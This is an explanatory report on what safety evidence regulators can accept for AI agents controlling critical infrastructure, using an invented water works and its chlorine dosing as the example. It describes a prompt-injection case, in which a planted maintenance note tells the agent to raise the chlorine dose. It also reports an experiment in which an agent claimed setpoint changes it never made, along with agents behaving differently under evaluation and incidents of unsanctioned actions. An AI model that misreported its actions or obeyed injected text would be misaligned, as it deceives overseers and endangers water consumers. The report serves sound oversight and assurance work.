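# What evidence of safety can regulators accept for AI agents in critical infrastructure?

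## What has to be shown before an AI agent may act on infrastructure?

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, drinking water, wastewater treatment, gas and transport. Computers have controlled much of their equipment for decades, and vendors now offer AI agents for the same plants. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human approval of each step. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) describes such systems as "increasingly integrated into mission-critical environments". A wrong action there can injure people or cut off their supply, so somebody has to decide beforehand whether the agent may act. What counts as evidence for that decision depends on how the plant works and exactly what the vendor claims.

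### The plant and its controllers

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that monitor and drive physical equipment. In its 2023 guide to OT security, the US standards institute NIST attributes many of the differences between OT and office computing to the fact that OT software affects the physical world.

The basic unit is the control loop. For example, when a pump injects chlorine into drinking water, sensors measure the flow of water and the amount of chlorine being added. A controller compares the resulting dose with a setpoint, the target value someone has entered, say 1.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre (mg/l). It speeds the pump up if the dose is low and slows it down if the dose is high. Then the sensors measure again. A cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the process. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small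 industrial computer that runs a stored program repeatedly. Operators rarely control the pump directly. They watch a screen and change setpoints. When sites are far apart, a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system sends measurements to a control room and setpoints back to the sites.

Whoever can change the setpoint indirectly controls the pump, because the controller will accurately hold the process at the setpoint even if that value is bad.

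Plant engineers usually sort this equipment into levels using a scheme called the Purdue model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA wrote with other US agencies and partners in six other countries, uses the same levels to place different kinds of AI. The right-hand column here gives examples from a water works.

| Level | What sits there | In a water works |
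|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Chlorine sensor, dosing pump |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC that runs the dosing pump |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Operator's screen, SCADA |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Archive of plant data, maintenance planning |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Billing, purchasing, email |

Models that predict equipment faults typically work at levels 0 to 3, according to CISA. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text and answer prompts in ordinary language, typically work at levels 4 and 5, among the business systems. An LLM agent that changes setpoints breaks this pattern because it acts on the pumps.

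### What an agent adds to ordinary automation

A PLC program does the same thing whenever its inputs and stored values are the same, and an engineer can read the program to find out what it will do. An engineer cannot read an LLM this way, and the same input can produce different outputs because developers usually build in randomness. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, a NIST concept note (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), lists deterministic behaviour among the sector's stringent requirements.

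An agent also has parts other than its model. The law firm Reed Smith, in a summary of government guidance on agents, lists an input stream, tools, permissions, external data sources, memory and an output stream. A change to any of these can change what the agent does, even if the plant stays the same. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a design in which one component monitors the raw PLC signals and translates them into events with a description of their meaning. Language model agents receive the events that concern their role and decide which commands to send in response, using a fixed format.

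A utility might want an AI agent to handle events that the designers of its ordinary automation did not foresee. In these events, operators read the alarms, procedures and plant diagrams and work out how to reach a safe condition without shutting down. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, propose using an LLM for this job, with a separate validator that checks every proposal before it takes effect. An agent is most useful in situations that nobody wrote a rule for, but these are hard to test because no test plan can list them all.

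Much of what has to be shown depends on how far the agent may go by itself. An agent that only advises displays its output on a screen. Emerson's new agents for power and water plants appear to be of this kind. Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* describes them as ranking alarms, looking for root causes and recommending actions. An agent that acts with approval prepares a command, which a person must release. An agent that acts alone sends the command itself. A person may be watching, but could step in, if at all, only after the command takes effect.

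In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) divide human oversight more finely, into four modes, but they also see the crucial distinction as between a supervisor who can override the system and a gatekeeper whose approval it needs before acting. They would require approval for decisions with grave consequences. They accept full automation where people cannot physically react fast enough, such as when balancing loads on a power grid within milliseconds, provided that the system's design and safeguards ensure safety.

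The evidence needed depends on whether the agent advises or acts alone. With an advising agent, part of the safety case rests on the operator, who can ignore bad advice but may also come to trust it too much. When an agent acts alone, the operator can only correct its actions afterwards, so the remainder of the case has to depend on the software and hardware around the agent. CISA takes a similar view in its guidance, asking operators to limit active AI control without a human in the loop. The water industry is still working out its position. Its guidebook on where agents have succeeded and where to avoid them will not appear until January 2027, according to Water Online's *SWAN Agentic AI Guidebook*.

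### Safety and security

In this field, safety means that the equipment does not physically harm anyone, and security means that nobody gets unauthorised access to the computers or data. The difference matters because vendors often offer proof of security to buyers who asked about safety.

In OT, a security failure can become a safety failure in very few steps. NIST warns of unauthorised changes to commands or alarm thresholds, and of false readings that hide such changes from operators or lead them to respond wrongly. An intruder may also interfere with the safety systems.

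An agent gives attackers another route. Suppose an attacker adds a sentence to a maintenance note telling the reader to raise the chlorine dose to its maximum before an inspection. If the agent reads the note and treats the sentence as an instruction, a failure known as prompt injection, it sends the request under its own valid login. The dose then goes up without anyone breaking into the controller, and the access records look normal.

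Perfect security would not be enough either, because an agent that no attacker has reached can still misread a sensor or misjudge how a storm will affect the river. Proof that only the agent can command the controller does not show what commands the agent will give.

### Evidence for what?

Assurance evidence is anything, such as a test, proof, analysis, log or inspection, that someone offers to justify confidence in a stated claim about a system. A log or test result is only a record until someone says what it is supposed to establish. Three questions then apply to each item of evidence.

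1. Which claim does it support?
2. How strongly does it support that claim?
3. Can someone independent of the developer check it?

An interlock is a device that stops a machine when a dangerous condition arises. An engineer can test one by feeding it a false high chlorine reading and watching whether the dosing pump stops. If it does, that single trial is only moderate evidence for the narrow claim that this interlock stops this pump at this reading, though inspecting the wiring adds a good deal. A state inspector can repeat all of this a month later without the manufacturer's help.

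*Narrow and Deep* (2026) reports experiments in which LLM agents changed setpoints on a live plant in 14 runs, always through a safety layer that could refuse their commands. The layer refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen of those named a setpoint that the run did not allow, nine exceeded a limit on total change, and one was too large a step. The agents brought the variable they were controlling into its target band in 12 of the 14 runs. The refusals are decent evidence that the layer enforced its limits, but they do not show that the other 36 commands were good. No setpoint changed by any other route, so the agents did not bypass the layer in those runs.

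The agents' own reports were much weaker evidence. In one run, an agent issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five setpoint changes in that time, and for four of them it gave a value supposedly read back from the plant. Twice it saw that the setpoint had not moved and attributed the difference to the plant. An inspector who had only the agent's messages would have recorded five changes that never happened.

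Independent records of this kind are not yet standard practice. *From Detection to Action* (2026) notes that in research on LLMs in process plants, actions rarely have a trace that others can audit, and are rarely checked explicitly against interlocks and operating limits before execution.

Three kinds of institution outside the company examine such evidence, each with different powers. A regulator is a public authority that applies the law to an activity and can permit, restrict or stop it. For US drinking water this is usually the state, which determines whether a plant's treatment removes or inactivates enough parasites and viruses under the federal rule in eCFR's *§ 141.72 Disinfection*. A certification body examines a product, or a company's processes, against a published standard and issues a certificate if it conforms. The certificate covers only that standard and the version examined.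 An auditor compares records and actual practice with stated requirements and reports where they differ. Auditors normally cannot license or stop anything, so the effect of a report depends on who reads it.

### An invented water works

This example uses an invented water works with real chlorine limits. Water works add chlorine to control microbes, and too little lets them survive. Far too much can irritate the eyes and nose and cause stomach discomfort and anaemia, as Oregon Health Authority's *Disinfectant Residual Monitoring* explains. The US limits apply to the residual, which is the chlorine left after some has reacted with other matter in the water. Under the federal rule, the residual in water entering the distribution network may not stay below 0.2 mg/l for more than four hours. The federal upper limit is 4.0 mg/l, which Illinois General Assembly's *Section 611.313 Maximum Residual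 Disinfectant Levels (MRDLs)* adopts. States can be stricter: the Missouri Department of Natural Resources requires at least 0.5 mg/l at the point of entry. The invented works treats 0.2 to 4.0 mg/l as its safe range at all times, without the four-hour allowance.

An AI agent at the works sends 200 setpoint requests a day, for the chlorine dose and for the speed of the pumps that send the water out. That is one request about every seven minutes, day and night. A person who had to approve each of them would probably soon approve by habit, so the works lets the agent act alone. Each request passes through three pieces of software on its way to the plant controller:

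1. A model-based filter, which is a second AI model, judges whether the request looks acceptable. Nobody can do more than estimate how often it errs.
2. A policy engine, which is ordinary software, compares the request with written rules and returns allow or deny. One rule caps the dose at 3.0 mg/l.
3. An API wrapper, a layer of software through which the agent's commands must pass, hands the permitted request to the controller.

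A separate hardwired interlock has its own chlorine sensor and cuts power to the dosing pump when the chlorine level rises above 3.5 mg/l, whatever the agent or the controller is doing. The works keeps its logs of requests and decisions in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine.

The operator of the works has to prove this claim to the regulator:

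> The agent will not cause water outside the safe chlorine range to reach customers.

The claim is about the water, but the policy engine's rules cover only requests, so the claim can fail without any rule being broken. Suppose the dose is 1.5 mg/l and the river water uses up 0.8 of it, leaving a residual of 0.7. After a storm, the dirtier water uses up 1.4 and the residual falls to 0.1, below the limit, even though the setpoint is well within the rules and the agent has sent no requests. If the works relies on the agent to adjust the dose, the agent caused this by not raising it. Sharma and Pursiainen count such errors of omission, where a system fails to act when it should, among the central weaknesses of AI in infrastructure.

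The interlock does not help here, because it guards only the upper limit. Its safe state, the condition in which the hazard it guards against cannot cause harm, is "dosing stopped". If the water keeps flowing in that state, customers get too little chlorine. The works could also stop the water. For systems without filtration, the federal rule allows automatic shut-off below 0.2 mg/l as one option, except where the state finds that a shut-off would create an unreasonable health risk or interfere with firefighting.

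The words "will not" also do not specify a failure rate. The agent makes about 73,000 requests a year, and the claim could mean that none ever leads to bad water, or that one does every ten years, or every thousand years. Industrial safety engineering grades required reliability in safety integrity levels, each with its own limit on failures. Until the operator of the works commits to such a limit, the regulator cannot say how much evidence would be enough.

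## What do current rules and official guidance ask operators to show?

The operator of the hypothetical water works has to commit to a failure limit before anyone can judge its evidence, but the main official texts on AI in infrastructure do not supply one. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) observe in *Load-Bearing* that few guardrails have emerged for AI even as it becomes essential to running the US energy grid and other critical functions. Most of what exists is voluntary guidance, which an operator can ignore without breaking any law.

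Voluntary standards may still come to bind operators in practice. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Lam (2026) expect any standard that NIST publishes to become the benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, and expect government buyers and insurers to copy it into their terms. An operator who skips a voluntary measure may therefore have to explain why in court. But a list of measures only helps a judge or regulator check whether the operator took them, not whether they worked well enough.

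The binding limits on US drinking water described earlier apply to the water itself, so the works must keep its chlorine residual in range whether a person, a PLC or an AI agent sets the dose. Those limits give the regulator a clear test of the result, but they do not specify what the operator should show about the agent beforehand.

### The 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology

The joint guidance that CISA and eight partner agencies published in December 2025 fits the works most closely, because the agencies wrote it for operational technology (OT). According to its disclaimer, following the guidance is voluntary.

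In a table of risks, the agencies warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions in industrial settings by itself and can make things up, so LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". Whether this rules out the dosing agent depends on what counts as a safety decision. Trimming the dose from 1.5 to 1.4 mg/l on a calm day mostly saves chlorine, while raising it after a storm keeps the water disinfected. The agent makes both changes with the same kind of request, so nobody can tell from the command alone which kind of change it is. To stay within the advice, the operator would have to show that something other than the agent keeps the residual above 0.2 mg/l, which the interlock does not do.

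The agencies advise operators to limit active AI control without a human in the loop, but they do not ban it. They advise limits partly because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. Where AI changes the control logic itself, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the state of the plant to decide when a person steps in. At the works, for example, an operator might have to approve any dose change while two chlorine sensors disagree.

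On testing, CISA and its partners recommend a sequence:

1. Operators start on infrastructure built for testing, where a crude imitation of the plant is good enough and trials are quick.
2. They move to more realistic systems that are still outside production, including hardware in the loop. In such a test, a real PLC receives simulated sensor readings and its commands drive a simulated pump.
3. They continue testing in production, but only after "sufficient" testing elsewhere.

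The guidance gives no figure for what counts as "sufficient", so a vendor could claim to have followed it after running ten simulated storms or ten thousand.

Operators should also set thresholds for returning to control without AI, such as a minimum level of safety or performance for the AI's outputs. The works might switch to a fixed dosing formula whenever the residual drops below 0.4 mg/l. An engineer can test this fairly well by feeding in a false reading of 0.39 mg/l and checking whether the formula takes over. It is harder to show that the formula and the staff can cope with a storm already in progress. The agencies warn that people who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

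The guidance includes one worked example with numbers, a fictional AI system that predicts faults in a generator. The system should cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and use no more than 80% of the network's bandwidth. The example sets no numerical limit on how often the AI may be wrong, and requires only that false alarms be "rare".

The agencies say that AI systems may not meet the rigorous safety standards that critical infrastructure requires, and that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT. The three technical documents they recommend, all from the European standards institute ETSI, concern security. An operator could therefore follow every recommendation and still have an agent that no safety standard covers. The agencies also regard it as an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for OT.

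### Guidance written for agents

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) deals specifically with LLM agents. Australia's national cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC, published it with five partner agencies, including CISA and its British counterpart. It is also advice rather than law. It covers agents in IT environments and refers readers to the 2025 guidance for OT.

The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never giving them broad access to critical systems. They also advise organisations to widen an agent's freedom in stages and narrow it again after failures. Dosing a town's drinking water is hard to call low-risk, so an operator following this advice would not let the agent act alone yet.

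An operator who calls each request low-risk still needs evidence for that claim, because small changes can add up. If each request changed the dose by 0.05 mg/l, twenty in the same direction would change it by 1 mg/l, and the agent could send twenty in under two and a half hours. Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) makes a similar point about automated cyber defence in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, where he calls for more research into how to prove deterministically that supposedly low-risk actions really are low-risk.

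ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a central policy decision point, one place where software decides whether to allow each request an agent makes. They give the example of a system that checks permissions only at startup, so an attacker who later takes over one of its components can keep using the old permission. The policy engine at the works checks every request as it arrives, so it would satisfy this recommendation even if its rules about chlorine were bad.

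A person should approve high-impact actions beforehand, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. The agencies suggest sorting actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Their examples of serious errors come from IT, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. Deleted records can sometimes be restored from a backup, but a mistake in treating water can't be undone once customers have drunk it. Under these criteria, a large share of the agent's 200 daily requests could need approval, an arrangement the works rejected.

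The passage on testing matters most to a regulator. The agencies write that methods for evaluating agents can be sensitive to small changes in meaning, vary with the scenario and reflect only part of real conditions, which makes it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. Agents may also behave differently during evaluation. These problems weaken the staged tests that many of the same agencies had recommended five months earlier. A hardware-in-the-loop trial is still worth doing because it can expose bad behaviour, but a clean result is less reliable evidence of what the agent will do in a real storm.

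They recommend assuming that agents may behave unexpectedly and putting resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until the methods improve. They also recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of looking for hazards in how parts interact as well as in the failure of single parts. An analyst using STPA lists the commands a controller can give, then works out when giving or not giving each one would be dangerous. This suits the works well, because the danger in the storm described earlier comes from a request that the agent never sends.

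The NCSC issued interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC warns organisations not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework. For riskier uses, it recommends a sandbox, which restricts what the agent can reach, along with human oversight, real-time monitoring and the ability to halt the agent immediately. Professional Security reports that an organisation should add further safeguards where the consequences of failure exceed what it will tolerate, and that each organisation has to set that limit itself.

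Two of these measures are weaker evidence of safety in a plant than in an office. A sandbox can keep the agent away from the billing system and the internet, but the agent needs access to the dosing controller to do its job, and it can do harm there. The ability to "pull the plug" is easy to demonstrate, but if somebody does so during a storm, the setpoint stays at 1.5 mg/l while the river water gets dirtier. The operator also needs to show what takes over the dosing after the agent stops.

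The closest these rules and guidance come to a pass mark is a readiness test in an earlier NCSC blog. Greenberg, writing for the news site DIGIT, reports that the NCSC considers an agent unready for deployment if an organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. An engineer can check monitoring and containment, but understanding is much harder to establish because the NCSC and its partners describe agents' decisions as opaque. The NCSC is preparing formal guidance to replace the interim advice and, according to DIGIT, expects good practice to change as evidence develops.

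### NIST's profile and what companies want from it

NIST has started work on a profile that would apply its general framework for managing AI risk to critical infrastructure, according to an April 2026 concept note by Sheh and Stanley. The profile would help operators tell developers and suppliers what they require of an AI system. The note lists deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation among the sector's needs. A system degrades gracefully if it loses performance gradually under bad conditions, and it is fail-safe if its failure leaves the equipment in a safe state.

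Taken literally, a need for deterministic behaviour would exclude most LLM agents, but the note's examples suggest that the predictable part can be a safeguard around the AI. One example is a robot or vehicle that acts autonomously but has "deterministic fail-safe controllers". Another is a monitoring system that watches for conditions outside those in which it has been verified. The only example that mentions AI agents has them responding to cyber incidents behind tested guardrails, and no example involves an LLM changing setpoints.

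In its concept note, NIST promises measurable steps but sets no evidence threshold. The *Concept Note* page, last updated on 7 April 2026, has the note and a mailing list but no draft of the profile. The similarly named Cyber AI Profile reached a preliminary draft in December 2025. It concerns cybersecurity and is voluntary for most organisations (Goodwin, *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance*, 2026).

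NIST had also asked the public how to secure AI agents, and it received more than 80 substantive replies in March 2026. Wallsten and Lam find that the most common position was to extend NIST's existing frameworks instead of building a new one. Several filers, including the AI company Perplexity and the security company CrowdStrike, wanted at least one deterministic enforcement layer outside the model. Two research organisations gave a good reason for this, citing attacks that adapt to a model's defences and get past them more than 90% of the time.

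Many filers would profit from their own recommendations:

| Who filed | What they asked for | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Okta and other identity companies | A verifiable digital identity for every agent | They sell identity services |
| Cognition, which makes coding agents | Isolation in virtual machines instead of lighter containers | A rule that favours this design would suit firms already using it |
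| Splunk and Elastic | Monitoring of agents while they run | They sell monitoring software |
| Trade associations | Voluntary guidance without detailed prescriptions | Lower compliance costs for members |
| The App Association | Rules that do not assume huge computing capacity | Small developers can stay in the market |

A commercial interest does not make a proposal wrong, and filers with nothing to sell also called for enforcement outside the model. Wallsten and Lam doubt that any one company could capture the process now, because the filers work at so many layers of the technology. They worry more about what happens after NIST picks a design and every other firm has to build to it. For the works, it matters more that the filings they list include some from banks and telecoms associations but none from an electricity or water utility.

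In a public comment, researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability between 99.9% and 99.999%, more than today's agents achieve. If the works counts failures per request and handles 73,000 requests a year, 99.9% would allow 73 failures a year, and 99.999% would allow about three every four years. That range includes both an alarming failure rate and a fairly good one, and the comment is not binding.

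In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents with AI agents, mainly during training and evaluation. The practices are voluntary and expressly not compliance guidance, according to the National Law Review.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and it would apply to the water works if the works were in the EU and its agent counted as high-risk. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Point 2 covers AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. An AI system at a water works is therefore high-risk under point 2 only if it is intended as a safety component.

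The Act is not entirely clear on whether the dosing agent is a safety component. Article 3 defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. The agent fits the second half of this definition, since customers are at risk if it fails to raise the dose. But Recital 55, an explanatory passage, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect people or equipment but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as water pressure monitoring. A vendor could therefore argue that the agent is ordinary process control and falls outside the list. This argument gets stronger the more the works depends on the agent. Recitals guide interpretation but cannot override an article, so a cautious provider would treat the agent as high-risk.

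The Act also has an exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. A provider that relies on it must document why the system qualifies. An agent that only sorts alarms for an operator might qualify, but one that sets the chlorine dose probably would not. The European Commission missed the Act's 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines with practical examples of what is and is not high-risk.

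The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate, later deadline. A private operator that installs an agent before December 2027 may therefore never have to meet the high-risk duties for that version.

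Once the duties apply, the provider must prepare a technical file before putting the system on the market or into service. The provider is usually the vendor, but a utility that turns a general-purpose model into a high-risk dosing agent becomes the provider. Annex IV lists the file's contents, and the right-hand column of the table shows how the main items apply to the works.

| What the file has to cover | For the dosing agent |
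|---|---|
| Intended purpose and version | Setting the chlorine dose and pump speed, with the exact release |
| Design and development, including parts from other companies | The underlying LLM, its instructions, tools and data sources |
| Human oversight | Who can stop the agent, and what they see on the screen |
| Tests, measures and results, in signed and dated reports | Simulated storms and the residuals that followed |
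| Foreseeable risks and how the provider manages them | Too little chlorine after a storm, and what prevents it |
| Monitoring once in use | Comparing the agent's requests with later chlorine readings |

The Act also requires automatic logging and human oversight. People must be able to supervise the system effectively and interrupt it, but they do not have to approve each action, so the Act does not prohibit an agent that acts alone.

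Article 9 goes further than the voluntary guidance because it requires the provider to fix measures and probabilistic thresholds before testing the system against them. These must be appropriate to the system's purpose, but the provider chooses the thresholds. One vendor could accept a bad residual once a year and another once a century, and each would have to defend its figure as appropriate. Article 15 likewise requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness without specifying a number.

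Harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written to support the Act, should eventually fill in some of this. A provider who follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The European standards bodies missed their original deadline in 2025, and the Commission gave the lack of standards as a main reason for proposing the delay.

The provider also assesses its own compliance. For infrastructure systems under point 2, Article 43 prescribes internal control, which involves no outside assessor. The provider checks its quality management system, examines the technical file, and confirms that its design process and monitoring match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system. The provider must repeat the procedure after a substantial modification. The Commission has the power to require outside assessment of these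 systems later.

The CE mark on a dosing agent is therefore not a sign that anyone independent has tested it. The file behind the mark is more useful, because authorities can demand to see it. They can also fine a provider who has not met the duties. Of the three questions raised earlier, the Act helps most with the third, whether an outsider can check the evidence, but that check may come only after the agent is in operation.

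### Electricity regulators in North America and Britain

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, which become binding in the US once the federal energy regulator approves them. Two of them constrain AI, though neither is about AI. One requires grid operators to staff their real-time control positions with people who hold a NERC certificate. An agent cannot hold one, so it can assist a certified operator but not replace them. The other requires utilities to test certain software changes to their most important control systems before installing them. The test checks whether the change weakens cyber security controls, so an agent that makes poor decisions about the grid could still pass.

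NERC has also published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations (2024), which is informational and adds no duties.

Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in the energy sector in May 2025. Ofgem wants companies to use AI in ways that are safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable, with more care where the risk is greater. The guidance creates no new obligations, and a company's existing licence conditions and legal duties apply whether or not it uses AI. Those duties include Britain's regulations on network and information systems, which require operators of essential services to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to the systems they rely on. A British network company therefore has a binding duty that covers its AI agents, but it has to make its own case for what is proportionate,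 and Ofgem can disagree.

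## Why is a measured success rate weak evidence for a safety claim?

Official guidance and the EU AI Act do not set failure thresholds, so a vendor can offer whatever figure its own tests produced. Suppose the supplier of the works' model-based filter reports that the filter stopped 99% of bad requests in a test. The operator can expect the same rate in service only if the bad requests there resemble the ones in the test, and they probably won't.

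### What a 99% result leaves out

Suppose the vendor tested the filter on 1,000 bad requests. 900 were crude, such as a dose of 10 mg/l, and 100 were subtle, such as cutting the dose to 1.2 mg/l just before a storm. The filter stopped all the crude requests and 90 of the subtle ones, or 990 in total. In service, the agent rarely requests 10 mg/l. If 80% of its bad requests are subtle, the filter stops only 92% of all bad requests. The share that gets through rises from 1% in the test to 8% in service, even though the filter hasn't changed.

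The percentage also leaves out how often the agent makes a bad request. If 1 in 100 of its 73,000 requests a year is bad, a filter that misses 1% of bad requests lets through about seven a year. If only 1 in 10,000 is bad, the same filter lets one through about every 14 years. No filter can stop the failure described earlier, in which the agent should have raised the dose but sent no request.

### How many trials a claim needs

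The best result any test can produce is no failures at all, so it is worth working out how much that would prove.

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p on every trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chance of failure in another. The probability of passing one trial is 1 − p, and the probability of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make a clean run very unlikely. Statisticians commonly draw the line at 5%, which gives

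(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n trials with no failures, the 95% upper limit on its failure probability is 3/n. If the true probability were higher than that, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The true probability could be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot show that.

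| Claim about each request | Failure-free requests needed | Time at 200 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 1 time in 100 | 300 | 1.5 days |
| Less than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 days |
| Less than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5 months |
| Less than 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 years |

A single failure in n trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. A tester who sees one failure in 3,000 trials can therefore claim only that the rate is below about 1 in 630, rather than the 1 in 1,000 they could claim with no failures. Similarly, a filter that stopped 99 out of 100 bad requests could have a true miss rate of nearly 5%.

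The same arithmetic applies to hours of operation. To support a failure rate below 1 in 10 million per hour, a system has to run for about 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years, without failing. That rate is about one failure every 1,100 years, which is close to the strictest reading of the works' claim. In general, the failure-free record has to be three times as long as the claimed interval between failures. To support a promise that bad water will occur no more than once in ten years, an operator needs 30 years without any.

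The strength of the evidence also depends on what counts as a trial. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes several ways to state a reliability requirement, including failures per hour and failures per demand, and treats the choice as a matter of judgment. At the works, most requests come on calm days when almost any sensible dose would do, so it is probably more useful to count each storm as a trial. If the river has 12 storms a year, 3,000 trials would take 250 years.

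### Software that has to be very reliable

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) examined software for uses such as flight control, where the usual requirement was a failure probability between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion for a flight of one to ten hours. They calculated that, for the strictest of these requirements, testing one copy would take over a million years on average to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

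Testers could instead predict a program's reliability from the history of its bugs. They run the program until it fails, programmers fix the fault, and a statistical model predicts the repaired version's reliability from the trend. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to a program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed bugs. To reach flight-control reliability on that trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

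Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures are found and fixed early. The remaining faults cause failures less often, so fixing each one improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that in some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running.

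They also argued that combining test results with other evidence, such as the quality of the development process, raises the level of reliability an engineer can justify, but not by enough to reach the highest requirements. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronic control systems, recommends statistical testing of software but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

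Butler and Finelli allow one exception, which applies to the works. If a system makes decisions slowly in service but testers can run it quickly, they can fit many years of decisions into a short test. The dosing agent sends a request only every seven minutes. If it needs ten seconds per decision and a simulated storm takes 200 decisions, one computer can run 3,000 storms in about ten weeks, so computing time is not a major obstacle. But Butler and Finelli point out that someone also has to determine whether each answer was right. In a simulation, that depends on whether the simulated river uses up chlorine the way the real one does.

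### When the agent and the filter share a weakness

Engineers often make up for an unreliable part by adding another, such as a filter that checks an agent's requests. If the agent makes a bad request 1 time in 100 and the filter misses 1 bad request in 100, multiplying the two rates gives a combined failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The multiplication is valid only if the filter's misses are independent of the agent's mistakes.

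Designers of critical software once hoped to get very high reliability by having separate teams write programs to the same specification and letting the programs vote on each output. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, as designers had assumed.

This can happen even if the teams have no contact, because some inputs are hard for everybody. Suppose 5% of the situations at the works are hard, and the agent and the filter each fail in a fifth of those and never otherwise. Each then has an overall failure rate of 1%. But the chance that both fail in a hard situation is a fifth of a fifth, or 4%, which is 1 in 500 across all situations. That is twenty times the rate of 1 in 10,000, and over a year it lets through 146 bad requests instead of seven.

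Testers also cannot easily establish that two programs fail independently when the target failure rate is very low. To show that a pair almost never fails together, they have to test it for as long as they would test any single system with the same target. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very high reliability, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

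An agent and a filter are probably more prone to failing together than two human-written programs, since vendors may build both on the same LLM or on models trained on much the same text. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites recent experiments in which agents that used the same model tended to fail together. It advises against multiplying the reliabilities of parts without evidence that the parts fail independently.

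Using a different model for the filter would probably help, but only with some failures. Pan and colleagues note that an extra stage without new information only reprocesses what the earlier stages had. If a fouled sensor shows a residual of 0.8 mg/l when the water has 0.1, an agent and a filter that rely on it will both accept the dose. A second sensor would then help the works more than a second model.

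### Assumptions that agents break

The 3/n limit depends on assumptions that are roughly true when a manufacturer tests a batch of identical valves but much less likely to hold for an LLM agent.

**Representative trials.** The test situations have to occur in about the same proportions as they do in service. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that no one could yet predict the reliability in one environment from a result in another.

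The wording of the text an agent reads is part of its environment. A vendor's testers may write in complete sentences, while night-shift operators at the plant write "cl2 low again, bumped it". In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reworded agents' instructions without changing their meaning and found that many models did noticeably worse. But most of those models coped well when a tool failed or data arrived in a different format.

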